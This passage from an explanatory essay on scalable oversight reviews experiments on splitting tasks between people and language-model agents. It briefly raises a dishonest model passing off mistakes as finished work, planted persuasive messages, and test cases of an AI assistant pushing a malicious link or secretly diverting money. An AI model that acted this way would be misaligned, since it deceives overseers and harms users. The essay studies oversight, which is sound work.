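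Committees of three got 64.5% of the questions right with this help, compared with 62.5% without it. The gain came entirely from questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone. On the questions it got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left the person nothing to fill in. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes.

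The result is still a reason to be cautious about closing the planner gap this way. A model that is confidently wrong will give its mistakes to the overseer as finished work and ask for help with other parts of the task, and a dishonest model could do the same on purpose.

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem, because their specialists only rule out answers to the whole question and nobody has to find good subquestions.

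### Which of these disputes could an experiment settle?

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that their dispute was largely technical, and Christiano wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results. Whether ordinary people can plan a task they couldn't do is a technical question that could be tested this way. Researchers could give non-experts problems whose answers only experts know, let them decide how to divide each one without anyone giving them a method, and compare their results with the experts' answers.

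Universality is harder to test. Researchers could keep adding workers and time to see whether the group goes on solving harder problems or levels off. A group that levelled off at a thousand workers might improve again at a million, so the experiment couldn't refute universality outright. Continued progress wouldn't prove that the group could reach every answer either. But if groups of very different sizes all got stuck on the same problems, that would be strong evidence against universality.

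Wentworth's argument from organisations is easier to test now than it was in 2022, because language models can fill every role. Copies of one model don't compete for careers, and a developer can refine their procedures over thousands of attempts. If the copies still waste most of their effort on misunderstandings, office politics was not the main problem. To test his worry about persuasive messages, researchers could plant false ones at the lowest level of hierarchies of different sizes and count how many change the final answer at the top.

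Researchers could test Dai's trade-off by varying how much text each worker sees, then measuring the quality of the work and how often a planted argument succeeds. They could start with translation, but Dai's main concern was whether workers would still notice what a user really wanted.

All these experiments need somebody who knows the right answer, or at least which messages are false. Yudkowsky worries most about a group whose work has gone beyond what anyone can check. Success on smaller problems would give more reason to trust such a group, but how much more depends on whether its methods keep working at that scale, and nobody could confirm that by comparing its results with known answers.

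## How well has splitting mental work done in experiments?

Few experiments on dividing mental work have tested the hardest case, in which nobody involved could do the whole task. In most, the workers could have done it alone with more time, or they received a plan from someone who already understood the job. These experiments still show a good deal about where divided work goes wrong, and some recent experiments with language models come closer to the hardest case.

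### Ten minutes each

In late 2018 Ought ran an experiment called Relay Programming. A volunteer spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the notes and code to someone new, who also had ten minutes. This continued until a player found the answer. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification paper, had suggested the game.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for each problem.

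Between them, 103 volunteer programmers worked for 48 hours, started 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that people working alone could have solved between 32 and 144 problems in that time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the relay. The players spread their effort thinly across the 40 problems, and the 15 problems that never reached a sixth person got at most 50 minutes of work. The organisers also didn't run a proper test of people working alone. They concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, who might have improved with practice.

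Players spent much of their time catching up. One recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten-minute turn. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code survived to the end. By then the program was too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in a single turn.

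The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task to do. One problem, for example, needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began labelling their notes so that others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

Wentworth cited this experiment against HCH, but it is stronger evidence against passing a job down a line of strangers than against splitting one. The relay players lacked time rather than understanding, since most of them could presumably have solved a problem in an afternoon. There was no planner, so each player had to decide what to do next. The website checked the final answers, but nobody was assigned to check the parts. Every player also read the whole problem, which factored cognition is meant to make unnecessary.

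### Typing errors and websites

Researchers studying crowd work (small paid jobs done online) had already found a better way to use strangers. *Soylent*, a 2010 add-on for Microsoft Word, sent documents to paid online workers to be shortened or proofread. When its designers simply asked workers to improve a paragraph, roughly 30% of the results were poor. Some workers fixed only the most obvious mistake, while others rewrote sentences that were already fine.

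The designers therefore split the job into three stages. In the *find* stage, several workers marked places that needed attention, and the system kept those that more than one or two of them had marked. In the *fix* stage, other workers each rewrote one of those places. In the *verify* stage, a third group voted out bad rewrites. A lazy worker could no longer choose the easiest mistake, because others had already chosen what to fix. In one test, the system caught about two-thirds of the errors, more than twice as many as Word's grammar checker.

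These workers were unreliable rather than weak. Anyone who writes decent English can proofread a paragraph, so the stages guarded against carelessness but did not extend what the workers could do. The designers also knew what proofreading involves, and they could use the same three stages on every paragraph.

*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), by Daniela Retelny and colleagues, studied 22 online workers in six teams, each with a website to build and a fixed plan to follow. The plans helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing course when they needed to. For example, if a designer discovers halfway through that customers need a different page, the person who could change the plan may no longer be available. The researchers suspected that this was a basic limit of fixed plans, because complex work always produces surprises.

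An overseer who wants small, separate subtasks faces the same problem. A worker has to see more than one piece to tell that the plan is wrong, but then the worker's subtask is no longer self-contained.

### Summarising a book from its summaries

OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) was an early attempt to oversee a model on a realistic task by splitting it into parts. To judge a summary of a novel, a person would normally have to read the novel, which takes many hours. The researchers cut each book into short sections. A version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

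People trained the model at each level by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They needed to read only the text from the level below, which might be a few pages of the novel or a handful of shorter summaries. The model could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book.

The researchers tested the models on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be discussed in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book and rated the model summaries from 1 to 7. Only about 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which was about the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5.

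This was impressive for 2021, but the summaries often read like lists of events. Splitting the work probably explains part of this. Suppose a detective notices in chapter 2 that a clock has stopped, and in chapter 30 the clock proves who did it. Whoever summarises chapter 2 has no reason to mention the clock. The person who checks the final summary against the summaries below it won't notice the omission, because those don't mention the clock either.

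The people in this experiment lacked time rather than ability, since any of them could have read the book. The researchers planned one way of splitting the work and used it for every book. Models can now read a whole novel in one go, so the reason to summarise one this way would be to let a person check the summary in pieces, not to get a better summary. The stopped clock would still be a problem.

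### One agent or several?

Language models have since made it easy to try many ways of dividing the same job. The main question for a designer is who chooses the subtasks. Yang and colleagues distinguish plans that people write in advance from plans that a model makes for each question. People's plans suit familiar processes and can include a step to catch mistakes that a model is known to make, but they can't adapt to an unusual question. A model can adapt its plan to the question, though it may leave out a necessary step or include irrelevant ones.

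Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents. (An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching the web, and respond to what happens. This Kim is not the one who measured shared errors.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks with known answers or automatic tests. In the simplest teams, three agents worked separately and the system combined their results without comparing them. In the *centralised* teams, a fourth agent divided the work among the other three and reviewed their results, for up to five rounds.

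The table shows the average share of tasks that each arrangement got right.

| Task | One agent | Three separate agents | Planner and three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Office work, such as email and calendars | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Research across many websites | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
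| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Two other designs let the agents talk directly to each other, with or without a planner. One of them did best on office work (66.4%) and website research (34.7%), but both were also far worse at Minecraft than a single agent.

Financial questions suited a team because the parts were fairly separate. One agent could look at news and regulation, another at company filings, and a third at how the business operated. The planner could then combine their findings. A single agent looked at these one after another, often not very thoroughly.

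A planner doesn't help much if it divides a job that should be left whole. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and made the wall. The centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the other two used up effort on messages.

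Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The general pattern held up better than their other results when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since adding a planner worsened results on the command-line tasks even though a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. That test had just 20 tasks per team, as did the one on software bugs.

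They also fitted a formula to predict which design would do best. It chose correctly for 87% of the cases they had left out when fitting it. But when they tried three newer models on website research, the formula picked the same complicated design for all three and was wrong each time.

### What a planner catches, and what it costs

The centralised planner also acted as a checker. Single agents failed to use something they had already established in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. The contradiction rate was also lower for centralised teams, at 9.1% compared with 12% to 19% for single agents. When Kim and colleagues also let the workers talk to one another, 12.4% of cases involved a misunderstanding or a clash over who was doing what, compared with 1.8% when they couldn't.

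In the study, teams of separate agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Planning and checking took a lot of effort. A single agent needed about seven turns for a task, a centralised team 28, and a team with both a planner and direct conversation 44. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents *n*. The researchers fitted it with

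2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents equal budgets, measured in tokens, but some of their figures seem inconsistent with this. Averaged over all the tasks, a single agent succeeded 46.6% of the time and a centralised team 46.3%, yet the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens. If the teams used three times as many tokens, some of their gains came from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

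*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher limit on team size for building web applications. Token use per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. But total token use rose throughout, and using fewer tokens per agent doesn't necessarily produce a better application. The figure of eight is useful to an employer, much like the number of women needed to keep one pin-whitener busy, but it doesn't show whether a team could build something that one agent couldn't.

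### How teams of models fail

A team's score shows little about what went wrong. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts study the records of seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. The researchers also noted that such systems often did barely better than a single agent on standard tests.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42% of failures were problems with the instructions or design, about 37% were agents working at cross purposes, and the other 21% were failures to check the work properly. These are shares of the failures that the experts identified, so they don't show how often the systems failed or how many failures a single agent would have avoided.

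The agents failed in ways familiar from office work. They ignored what other agents had told them, didn't ask when an instruction was unclear, lost track of the conversation, or repeated steps. Few of these failures come from a lack of skill at the subtask. In *ChatDev*, one of the systems in the study, people fixed the order of work in advance, from design through coding and review to testing. Even with a sensible plan like this, a system can fail if the reviewer doesn't read the code properly.

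Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone would not prevent all these failures. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they wrote that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes repeating each small step several times and taking the consensus answer, which won't help if all the agents are following the same bad instruction.

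Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show how checking can fail even when it is part of the plan. In both, agents were estimating the probability of events. In the first case, they worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the second, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and a minority that had been right gave in. Adding more agents could easily make either problem worse. These are single cases, so they don't show how common the problems are.

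Most of these systems let the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) instead examines agents that each keep their own private information, as workers with self-contained subtasks would. It lists some failures with no equivalent in the earlier study, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. Some familiar failures also get worse, such as changes to a job's scope as one agent passes it to another. Private information does remove a few problems, such as losing shared history, because these agents have none.

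None of this research tested weak workers specifically. It does make Wentworth's worry about organisations seem less specific to people, since the agents had no careers to protect and still misunderstood one another and ignored messages. Shah's reply still holds, because these were mostly general-purpose models in newly built systems, and nobody had spent thousands of hours teaching them to work together.

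### Giving people the parts a model can't do

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, came closer to the hard case. They aimed to use people only where a model needed help. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them all and rated its confidence in each answer. People also had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 80%, and could correct the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

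Xu and colleagues tried this method on questions where GPT-5-mini had been least confident, and reported results for 122 of them. The participants were paid online workers, not experts, though they could search the web. A majority vote of people working alone got 35.2% right, and GPT-5-mini, the planner, got 37.7% right alone. So both the planner and the workers were too weak for most of the questions.

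Splitting the questions made the results worse, with 29.5% right. The table gives the number of correct answers for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading a long story | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and general reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
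| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **43** | **46** | **36** |

The whole shortfall came from the questions about deception. On the other 105 questions, the split method got 36 right, people alone got 34 and the model alone got 32. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

In the deception questions, people read a conversation or a record of an AI assistant's work and had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. One assistant posed as a gardening tutor while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this question into ten gardening subtasks, on weeds, ground cover and how to keep cats away. Another assistant was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account, and the fourteen subtasks for that question were about matters such as spreadsheet columns and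 checking payments. No subtask in either case was to judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious.

This is an example of the planner gap, like the clinic's question sheet that left out temporary stores. The result is still remarkably bad, because guessing should have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. The final answers may not have addressed the question at all.

The model also failed to identify when it needed help. On the deception questions, its confidence didn't predict whether it was right. In two of the three sets, it passed fewer than one in twenty subtasks to a person. On some science questions, its confidence was at least 90% for every subtask, it passed none to a person, and its final answer was still wrong. Garicano's firm relies on workers to pass up the problems they can't solve, so it would have the same difficulty with workers like this.

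Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to include subtasks about the assistant's behaviour when a question is about deception. This would probably help a great deal, but it relies on knowing what the plan left out, which the researchers knew because they already had the answers. An overseer facing a new kind of problem might not notice until much later that the subtasks were about something irrelevant, such as gardening.

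### Where splitting did help

The factual questions divided well because answering them often took several separate facts. An example is a question about which politician took up a post in the year of some other event. People looked up the facts that GPT-5-mini was unsure of, and the model put them together. Some of this success may come from the people having a search engine, since the researchers compared them with a model that answered from memory.

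The long stories are a weaker example than they look, because people contributed almost nothing. The split method did much better than people working alone, but GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the subtasks, and the final score was the same as the model's score when working alone.

The very hard questions are more interesting because neither the people nor the model had got any right alone. With the work split up, they got two right, one about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. The smaller questions seem to have given people something they could search for. The ambitious claim about division needs successes like these. But people also got two of the very hard questions right when the model showed them its two most likely answers, without splitting the work. Two correct answers out of eleven are too few to settle much.

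Showing people the model's two best guesses was also better overall, at 38.5%, but the benefit came mostly from questions where the model was right. When it was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. The split method didn't lead people towards the model's answers like this. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to people not seeing the answers, but they describe a website where people did see them, so the explanation is doubtful.

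On the full test of 952 questions, the researchers also tried using whichever answer was more likely to be right, the person's or the model's. The best version scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the confidence ratings were not good enough to identify those questions. The participants weren't experts, so specialists might have added more.

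### A weak team against one strong model

The most direct experiment would compare a team of weaker models with one stronger model on the same tasks and at equal cost, with one of the weaker models planning how to divide the work. None of these studies met all of these conditions. The table shows what they did instead.

| Study | Were the workers weak for the whole task? | Who planned the split? | How did anyone check the parts? |
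|---|---|---|---|
| Relay Programming | They only lacked time | Each player in turn | Mostly nobody did |
| *Soylent* | No, but they were unreliable | The designers | Other workers voted |
| Book summaries | They only lacked time | The researchers | People compared summaries with the text below |
| Kim and colleagues | On many tasks | A model, in the teams that had a planner | The planner reviewed the results |
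| Cemri and colleagues | Not tested | Depended on the system | Depended on the system |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, on most questions | GPT-5-mini, also weak | People answered the parts it was unsure of |

Kim and colleagues provide two partial substitutes for the missing experiment. In one, they gave the website research tasks to centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company.

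| Company | Strong planner, weak workers | Weak planner, strong workers | Strong models in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% | 43% |
| Google | 18% | 23% | 37% |

A strong planner did not make up for weak workers, which counts against Prony's model of a skilled planner directing people who only add, at least on tasks like these. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak planner did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one. But each team did at most 100 tasks, so these gaps of two to five percentage points could be chance. The Anthropic figures are also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives Anthropic's all-strong team 32% instead of 43%, and at 32% it would rank below both mixed teams.

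The other substitute, which comes from the test on newer models and again involves website research, is more encouraging. Working alone, GPT-5.2 got 45% of the tasks right and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash got 34%. A centralised team of Gemini 3.0 Flash agents got 48%. The team did at least as well as the stronger model, even though its planner and workers were all weaker at the task. The three-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but the fourteen-point improvement over a single Gemini agent is harder to dismiss.

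Even so, this wasn't a comparison at equal cost, and using equal numbers of tokens wouldn't make it one. If a weak model costs a twentieth as much per token as a strong one, a team of weak models using the same number of tokens would cost only a twentieth as much. A fair test would put the rest of the money towards more workers, more votes or a second attempt at the plan. It would also have to include tasks that the strong model usually fails, with answers available to the researchers but not to the planner. Otherwise a win for the weak team might show only that it was a cheaper way of doing what one strong model could already do.
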